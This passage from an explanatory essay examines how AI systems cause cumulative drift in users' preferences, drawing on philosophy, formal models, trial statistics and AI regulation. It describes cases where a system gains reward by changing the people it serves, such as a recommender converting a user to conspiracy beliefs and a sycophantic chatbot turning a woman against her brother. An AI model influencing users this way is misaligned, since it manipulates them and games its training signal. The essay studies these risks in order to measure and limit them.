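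### Giving every self a weight

Pettigrew's own solution is to stop looking for a single judge. He treats a person as a group of selves who exist at different times, and compares the current self to a chief executive who has to decide on behalf of them all. The current self gives each of the others a weight and chooses the option with the highest weighted average. For an earlier self with weight *w* and one later self, this gives:

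value of a life = w × earlier self's score + (1 − w) × later self's score

Suppose the woman's old life scores 10 for her January self and 3 for her December self, while her new life scores 4 and 9:

| | January self | December self | Equal weights | 60% to January | 40% to January |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old life | 10 | 3 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| New life | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

The average favours the old life if January gets more weight than December, the new life if it gets less, and neither if the weights are equal. So in this case, averaging only turns the original question into one about weights.

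The tie also depends on the assumption that a point means the same to both selves. If the December self scores just 10% more generously, her scores become 3.3 and 9.9, and the new life wins by 6.95 to 6.65 with equal weights. Nobody has a reliable way to check whether a 9 means as much to a person this year as it did last year.

The example simplifies Pettigrew's rule, in which only the selves who would exist in a life score it. If the woman had kept her old life and her old tastes, no ambient-loving December self would exist to give that life a low score. Her later self would still give it 10, and the old life would score higher than the new one however the selves were weighted. But she might have changed even without the systems, so the old life's score depends on who she would have become without them, which is the baseline problem again.

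Pettigrew thinks that equal weights make it too easy for people to abandon their values. In his example, Aneri must choose between becoming a conservation officer and joining the police. Her past, present and future selves would each score conservation work 6. Her past and present selves score police work only 2, but the training would change her values so that her future self scored it 18. With equal weights, police work wins by about 7.3 to 6. By the same reasoning, people in an oppressive society could be better off learning to like the oppression than fighting it. Pettigrew therefore gives more weight to selves whose values are closer to the present self's. In Aneri's case, conservation work wins if her future self gets less than a quarter of the total weight.

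This works well for a big decision with foreseeable effects, but less well for drift. In January the woman can't predict her December tastes, so she can't give them less weight for being distant. She can probably predict her tastes a week ahead, and these will be very close to her current ones. If she applies the rule every week, nearly identical selves could approve each small change. By December her January self is distant and gets little weight. The rule would then miss cumulative drift in much the same way as a per-interaction test.

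Pettigrew's proposal would allow a nudge if the weighted averages favour it both before and after it happens. This rules out the unhappy adoption, because with three quarters of the weight on the current self, parenthood averages 99 against 120. But it permits some nudges that the person currently opposes. Another man values life without children at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 if he adopted. Parenthood averages 38, above the 12 for life without children, so the government may nudge him. With those weights, any later score for parenthood above 24 would be enough. A system that made people love whatever it gave them would often pass, unless the later self received less weight the further her values were from the current self's.

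Pettigrew acknowledges that other people's weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set any. In those cases he would allow a nudge only if there were strong evidence that the person would have chosen weights that favour it. Otherwise a government could shape its citizens' goals, which he considers an abuse of power. He suggests that the same objection may apply to anyone with great power over a person's life. A company whose assistant talks to someone every day might have that much power, though a music service probably wouldn't.

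### An informed and reflective self

Another candidate is the person as she would be if she knew all the relevant facts and thought carefully. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to bring about only changes that people endorse on reflection. This judge is appealing because she can correct both of the others. She knows what ambient music is like, which the January self didn't, and how her chatbot arrives at its replies, which the December self may not.

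The trouble is that the person reflecting starts with either January's values or December's. Pettigrew notes that people's preferences about what to prefer often change along with the preferences themselves. A person who has grown attached to a chatbot may also have come to want that attachment. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she wishes she wanted to. Her reluctance seems more trustworthy, and more truly her own, than her considered view.

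Any description of ideal reflection also includes contested judgements. Suppose a man is reluctant to raise his pension payments from £140 to £200 a month because he cares little about his distant future. Whether his reflective self would approve of a nudge to pay more depends on whether ideal reflection should remove that indifference as a bias or respect it as a preference, and economists and philosophers disagree about this.

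Reflection is most useful where the two selves disagree about facts. A bank statement could bring the woman's January and December selves to agree on whether her brother repaid a loan, but no document could settle whether folk is better than ambient music.

### Approving of the process

The remaining option is to judge the change by how the person got from one life to the other, without ranking the two lives. Pettigrew describes a man called Giang who values seriousness above everything but wishes he were slightly more open to frivolity. He admires how a friend balances the two, and he knows that spending more time with her will make him more like her. If he chooses to spend that time with her, he will have approved of both the direction and the method before the change began. Someone who asks a music service to broaden her taste is in a similar position.

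Most drift isn't like that, and approval after the event has the weakness that Pettigrew's adoptive father illustrates. Colburn offers a way round this by arguing that a preference isn't properly a person's own if its explanation has to stay hidden from her in order to work. For instance, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some, thinking this is because ice cream is delicious. If they learned the real cause, they would have to find another reason for the desire or come to see it as an unwanted craving. The test is therefore whether the preference could survive their knowing where it came from, rather than whether they approve.

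This test separates two changes that the woman approves of equally. She could cheerfully say, "I like this music because my speaker played it until it grew on me." She would find it much harder to say, "I think my brother takes advantage of me because my chatbot agrees with whatever I tell it," and still think he does. The effusive emails are in between, since she may not care where her phrases come from.

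Colburn's test seems the most promising of these for AI influence because it doesn't require anyone to say which life is better. But applying it requires knowing what caused a preference, and most of the evidence on drift can't establish that for an individual. An influence can also be entirely open and still be bad for people. For example, a man may know exactly why he can't put an app down. Colburn claims that freedom from hidden influence is necessary for a preference to be a person's own, but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

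### What should a system aim for?

Unlike philosophers, developers who train an AI system to satisfy people have to answer this question, even if they don't notice they are doing so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show this with a formal model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Several of them had also worked on the recommender simulations described earlier.

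Engineers usually give a system one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation. In this model, the score also depends on the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change that state. The same action can therefore score well for one of her possible selves and badly for another. If no single way of behaving is best for all of them, the mathematics doesn't determine what the system should do.

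In the main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores a showing at −100. One showing turns him into a believer, who scores further showings at +100. He returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. If the designers add up the scores Bob gives at each step, the total is −100 after one showing, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

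Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Six of them differ mainly in whose preferences they use, and most have rough counterparts in current practice:

| Preferences that count | Rough counterpart | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Recommenders trained for long-run engagement | It can pay to change her early and collect high scores later |
| Her final ones | Chatbots trained on people's ratings of their replies | Any influence that leaves her pleased is worthwhile |
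| Her initial ones | Systems that learn what she wants once, then pursue it | She can't change her mind |
| Those she would have had without the system | Research on limiting preference shifts | The system can't help her improve on them |
| Her current ones, one step ahead | Short-sighted recommenders | Clickbait pays, although it later costs her trust |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Methods that correct for people's biases | Someone has to choose the set |

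The comparison with chatbots suggests one reason for sycophancy. If people rate a reply after reading it, a model can earn a high rating by being right or by persuading them that it is, and the ratings alone don't distinguish between the two.

Judging a change by a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that the person will keep them. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. A system that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then score every further step at −10.

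A seventh objective lets a system serve the person's preferences at each moment, but only if they develop exactly as they would have without it. In most of the examples, the only way to meet this condition is to do nothing. The last objective permits influence, but only if every self the system could produce would be at least as well off as with no system:

for every possible self: expected score with the system ≥ expected score if it does nothing

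Among the policies that meet this condition, the system must choose one for which no alternative would be better for some selves without being worse for others. This approach tends to favor inaction. In the worked example, if doing nothing would preserve the woman's old life, her January self would veto the new one, because that self rates the new life 4 and the old one 10.

The condition is even stricter than it looks, because it gives a veto to selves who may never exist. Suppose a speaker could make a jazz lover hate jazz by playing some strange sequence of tracks. One of her possible selves would then hate jazz and prefer silence, so the condition would forbid the speaker from playing her jazz, even though she loves it now. The more ways a system can change people, the more possible selves can veto its actions. Designers could ignore the far-fetched selves, but they would then be deciding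 which selves deserve a say, which this objective was meant to avoid.

No formula seems sufficient to make that decision. Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing Bob can seem desirable when the same numbers come with a different story. The same is true of the woman's scores. If she had been drinking heavily in her old life and was sober in her new one, most people would side with her December self. If she had joined a cult, they would side with her January self, even though the scores would still be 10 and 3 against 4 and 9.

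The model also can't directly represent how a person feels about being changed, so it can't capture Giang's wish to be less serious or the count's fear of losing his ideals. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A friend who thought the woman was being unfair to her brother could say so, and she could argue back. The friend would also remember what she used to say about her brother.

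## Can a test count the total influence?

A friend can compare the woman with the person she was in January. To do the same for millions of people, a company or regulator would need a test that measures how much their preferences have changed and how much of that change an AI system caused. Such a test is possible, but it has to cover months of use, because the effect of a single suggestion is too small to detect.

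### How many people a test needs

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups at the usual 5% significance level. With the effect measured in standard deviations (SD), they need roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / effect² ≈ 15.7 / effect²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Researchers can manage with fewer if they also record everyone's views beforehand, because they can then allow for differences that already existed. If people's earlier and later answers have a correlation of r, the number falls to:

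people per group ≈ 15.7 × (1 − r²) / effect²

| Effect | No adjustment | r = 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 390 | 140 | 75 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 4,900 | 2,600 |
| 0.005 SD | 628,000 | 226,000 | 119,000 |

Kalla estimated that eight weeks of stealth persuasion had an effect of 0.034 SD. With about 1,050 people in each group, his experiment could have reliably detected an effect of that size only if r was about 0.96. A reasonable guess for the effect of a single suggestion is 0.005 SD. Detecting that would take an experiment with over a million people, which very few organisations could run.

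If the influences accumulate, their total over a year is much easier to detect than a single influence. A weekly influence of 0.005 SD, with 95% retained from week to week, adds up to about 0.093 SD after a year. Detecting that total takes about 1,800 people per group, roughly 350 times fewer than detecting one influence. If only 50% were retained each week, the year's total would be 0.01 SD, and the test would need 157,000 people per group. So a year-long trial of a few thousand people would probably miss drift that stays tiny but would have a good chance of finding drift large enough to matter.

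The researchers also have to decide which preferences to ask about. In January nobody would have known to ask the woman about her brother. If the researchers cover forty topics, about two will show a significant difference by chance, and a standard correction for this roughly doubles the number of people they need.

A trial needs a comparison group however many people take part, because opinions can change without the influence being tested. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) simulated populations of AI agents that discussed eight claims. With no campaign, average opinion moved by up to 0.15 in either direction on the study's scale. On a claim about the MMR vaccine, this background drift made up about two fifths of the total change when campaigns were competing. Researchers can rerun the same simulated population without the campaign and subtract the result, but they can't rerun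 a person's year. A trial can therefore estimate the average effect on a group, but not how much of one woman's change her speaker caused.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose a formal limit that they call bounded influence. Someone first chooses a baseline policy, which is another way the system could behave, such as intervening as little as possible. At each time t, the divergence is the distance between the preferences a person would be expected to have under the actual system and under the baseline. A system is acceptable only if it meets two conditions:

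divergence at time t ≤ δ_max, for every t

divergence at time 0 + divergence at time 1 + … + divergence at time T ≤ B

Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as the largest permitted shift in a single step and B as the budget for cumulative influence.

The first formula doesn't match that description. The divergence at time t is the whole gap from the baseline, including the effects of earlier steps, so the formula limits how far a person has moved in total, not how fast she is moving. Suppose a speaker shifts a listener's taste by 0.01 a day, none of the shift fades, and δ_max is 0.02. A limit on each day's shift would permit this indefinitely, but under the formula as written, the gap exceeds the limit on day three, when it reaches 0.03.

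Suppose we take the limit to mean each day's shift, as Kanwal and Tran seem to intend, and set the budget B at 0.5:

| Day | Shift that day | Gap from baseline | Sum of the gaps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The speaker never breaks the daily limit but exceeds the budget on day ten. The budget detects a build-up that a check on each step would miss.

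But the listener has moved by only 0.10 when the sum reaches 0.55. The sum grows every day that she remains away from the baseline, whether or not the speaker is still influencing her. If the speaker stopped on day nine, her gap of 0.09 would still push the sum over the budget the next day. To stay within the budget, the company would have to reverse a taste that she may enjoy. Even if half of her shift faded each day, so that the gap never exceeded 0.02, the sum would pass 0.5 by day 27.

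A simpler rule would limit the gap itself, as the first formula does if δ_max is set high enough. With a limit of 0.2, the speaker could keep shifting the listener's taste for twenty days. After that it would have to stop, but she could keep the taste she had acquired.

Both conditions also compare expected preferences, which a company would have to estimate from groups of users, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. A sycophantic chatbot might push people's opinions further apart without changing the group average. If opinions follow a bell curve centred on neutral and everyone moves 0.3 standard deviations further from the middle, the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by about 25%. Testers should therefore compare the spread of the two groups as well as their averages. They need a comparison group for this too, because the variance of opinion in the simulated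 populations shrank by 29 to 45% without any campaign.

Because nobody can observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do in a fixed situation. A music service could offer everyone the same twenty tracks every few months, in random order and without recommendations, and compare the choices of people who had used different recommenders. This would avoid a weakness of ordinary logs, which reflect both what people wanted and what the system offered them.

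Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of baseline, the measure of distance and the size of both limits. A budget can therefore state how much influence is too much only after someone has decided, and that decision still depends on a way of measuring drift.

### Five ways to look for drift

Companies and researchers could use several existing methods to measure or limit total influence. Each covers something that a per-interaction test misses.

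| Method | What it adds | Who could run it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a random group off a feature for a long time | The total effect of one feature, including its effect on later options | The company | Low if it uses existing logs, higher if it adds surveys |
| Repeated surveys of attitudes | Change from all systems and other causes together, without relying on memory | Universities, statistics offices, regulators | A lasting record of people's opinions |
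| Auditing many outputs | A consistent slant that no single output reveals | Anyone with access to the system | None with simulated users, high with real conversations |
| Scheduled reviews for users | A comparison with choices the user has forgotten | The company, or an app the user controls | A detailed personal history |
| Resets | A break in the loop between past choices and new suggestions | The user, if the company allows it | Usually none, since it deletes data |

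A long-running comparison group, often called a holdout, gives the best evidence of cause. If a company with 100 million users withheld a new feature from 1% of them for a year, that group of a million would be large enough to detect an effect of 0.005 SD on anything the company logs. Attitudes are harder to measure because people have to answer questions. If 5% of the holdout answered, and the company got answers from an equal number of users who had the feature, it could detect an effect of about 0.018 SD. This scale is realistic, since Twitter's holdout had nearly two million daily users.

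Only the company can run a holdout this large, and it has little reason to publish an unfavourable result. Outsiders can pay people to stop using a system, as Zhao and colleagues did for two weeks. Their participants had to be willing to accept $40 a week, and at that rate keeping 1,800 people off AI for a year would cost about $3.7 million. Holdouts also become less informative as a technology spreads, because people without one company's assistant can use another's.

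Surveys can cover influences from every company, since researchers ask about the person and not the product. They also record what people thought at the time, which matters because the people who wrote with Jakesch and colleagues' biased assistant misremembered their earlier views. But surveys alone can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of age, friends and the news, so they are most useful when combined with a holdout.

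An audit of a system's outputs can detect a slant with far less data than an experiment needs to detect the slant's effect on users. For example, the invented writing assistant's suggestions split 55 to 45 on some issue, which might move a writer by 0.025 SD per session. An auditor would need only about 780 suggestions for an 80% chance of detecting the slant, while an experiment to detect its effect on writers would need about 25,000 people in each group. An audit is therefore a good early warning, although it can't show whether anybody's views have changed.

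Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues applied this approach on a large scale in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. They ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten AI models and had a language model score them on 809 measures of behaviour. The models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. They did worst at supporting users' own learning and skills, where they avoided undesirable behaviour 16.3% of the time. In 83.3% of the cases that human experts reviewed, most of the experts agreed with the automated scores. Because the users were simulated, the benchmark doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy, but it measures only how the models behave, not how people change.

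Developers can also audit real conversations. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) analyses 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models to find out how often they undermined users' judgement about beliefs, values or actions, and concludes that the potential for this appears to be growing. Real conversations are better evidence than simulated ones of what people encounter, but they are much more private. Even a large sample may contain few of the most relevant ones. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, relationships and personal reflection accounted for only 1.9% of messages. An auditor who counts troubling conversations also needs to know whether forty of them came from forty people or from one. This requires linking each person's conversations over time, which intrudes further on their privacy.

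A scheduled review would show the user herself how her choices have changed. In December the woman might see that folk had fallen from 70% of her listening to 30%, or read what she wrote about her brother in January. Companies have begun to offer simpler tools. In July 2026 Anthropic introduced a way for people to reflect on how they use Claude. ChatGPT reminds users to take breaks during long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. These reminders respond only to exposure within one session, so someone who reads twenty replies every evening for a year might never see one.

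By the time someone reads a review of how her preferences have changed, she may already approve of the changes, and whoever designs the review decides which ones she sees. There is also little reason to expect information alone to undo an influence, since warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its effect. A review could still help someone who hadn't noticed a change and is unhappy with it once she sees it.

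Resetting a system clears the history it uses to personalise suggestions. This could interrupt a loop in which early choices determine later options, but it wouldn't change the person or anything she had saved, such as the accounts she follows. A reset is more useful as an experiment. If the company reset the system for a random group of listeners and they went back to folk, the old recommendations had probably been sustaining their interest in ambient music. If they still chose ambient music from a varied selection, the taste had probably become their own. The company would have to keep records of earlier choices to make this comparison, which would remove much of the reset's privacy benefit.

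### What existing rules cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a law on accumulated influence. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective or with the effect of distorting behaviour", as the law firm Wiggin summarizes it. The ban applies only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. According to a recital, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't itself a rule, such harm may accumulate over time.

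The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the prohibition. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and anyone assessing its severity should consider cumulative effects. The guidelines are not binding, and they retain a demanding condition: the technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

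This covers some drift but probably not most of it. A company doesn't need to intend the distortion, and many small harms can count together. But there must also be a prohibited technique, and playing a song someone may like is neither subliminal nor deceptive. A new taste in music is also hardly a significant harm. A chatbot that turned the woman against her brother might do psychological harm, but a regulator would have to show that its agreement was manipulative or deceptive, and that she would have decided differently without it. Showing the second would require the same baseline as any other test of drift.

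The penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as "highly fragmented and decentralized". That makes it less likely that one authority will examine the combined effect of several companies' systems on the same people.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), the published rules for its own models, OpenAI committed not to let anyone use them for manipulation at scale or to undermine human autonomy. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The model should also approach questions objectively by default, and shouldn't take a side just because it thinks the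 user wants it to. This rule matters for accumulation because such agreement could push a person the same way every evening.

OpenAI also takes a position on which of a person's selves the model should serve. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. The model may raise these considerations, for instance before the user sends an angry email, but it mustn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. Mowshowitz approves of much of the document but complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give the model little guidance on hard cases. Slow drift is surely a hard case, because no single request has to look unwise.

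Some of OpenAI's defaults may give less protection the longer someone uses the model. The 2025 Spec lets a user's history override the weakest defaults without an explicit request, and Mowshowitz reports that they remain weak in the new version. If earlier conversations helped shape that history, the model could gradually relax these defaults in response to preferences it had influenced. OpenAI makes its objectivity default stronger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI also admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

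Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), asks its models to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate interests. It accepts a person's reliance on the model if she would endorse that reliance on reflection. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* warns that people who spend a long time with AI systems can enter feedback loops that consistently validate their views.

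The instructions in these documents could reduce drift if the models follow them, but they don't measure what happens to users. A model that tries to protect a user's long-term interests has only the current conversation and perhaps some notes to go on. Neither shows how the user would have developed without the model. A developer could test whether the instructions work by randomly assigning users to one of two differently trained models for several months, then comparing the two groups' attitudes.

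### Objections to limiting total influence

Whether a system's influence exceeds a limit depends heavily on the baseline, and no baseline is neutral. Suppose that over a year, the preferences of people with a smart speaker move 0.15 SD towards ambient music, those of people who listen to the radio move 0.10 SD the same way, and those of people who play their own records move 0.05 SD the other way. The speaker's effect is 0.05 SD compared with the radio and 0.20 SD compared with the records, so it would exceed a limit of 0.1 SD only if the records were the baseline.

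This objection is a good reason not to let a company choose its baseline after seeing the results, but a weaker reason not to measure at all. A regulator could name two or three baselines in advance and require results for each. If a system exceeded the limit against all of them, the company couldn't blame the choice of baseline.

It is harder to solve the problem that no one sees all the systems. With a limit of 0.2 SD for each system, the woman's three could together move her by 0.6 SD, but dividing the limit by three would be too strict for someone who uses only one. Software on her devices could record her use of all three, much as Zhao and colleagues' browser extension tracked and blocked services from many companies. But it would have to read her emails, her listening history and what she tells her chatbot, so it might intrude on her more than the drift it was meant to measure. A reasonable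 compromise would be to survey a panel of volunteers who agree to share this information. This wouldn't protect each user, but it could show which combinations of systems deserve attention.

A limit could also block changes that people welcome. An influence budget measures how far preferences move, so it makes no distinction between discovering jazz, losing interest in drinking and growing cold towards a brother. Companies might respond by showing people fewer new things, because familiar suggestions are the safest way to avoid shifting anyone's taste. Exempting changes that users ask for would help a listener who wants to broaden her taste, but a company could then get around the limit by prompting users to ask for changes.

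For these reasons, a budget seems better suited to triggering an investigation than a ban. If a holdout showed that a chatbot had moved its users' attitudes to their families by more than 0.2 SD in a year, the company could be required to audit the chatbot's replies for a consistent slant and to ask users whether they had wanted the change. A music service that exceeded the same threshold because its listeners had discovered jazz could explain that and continue operating.
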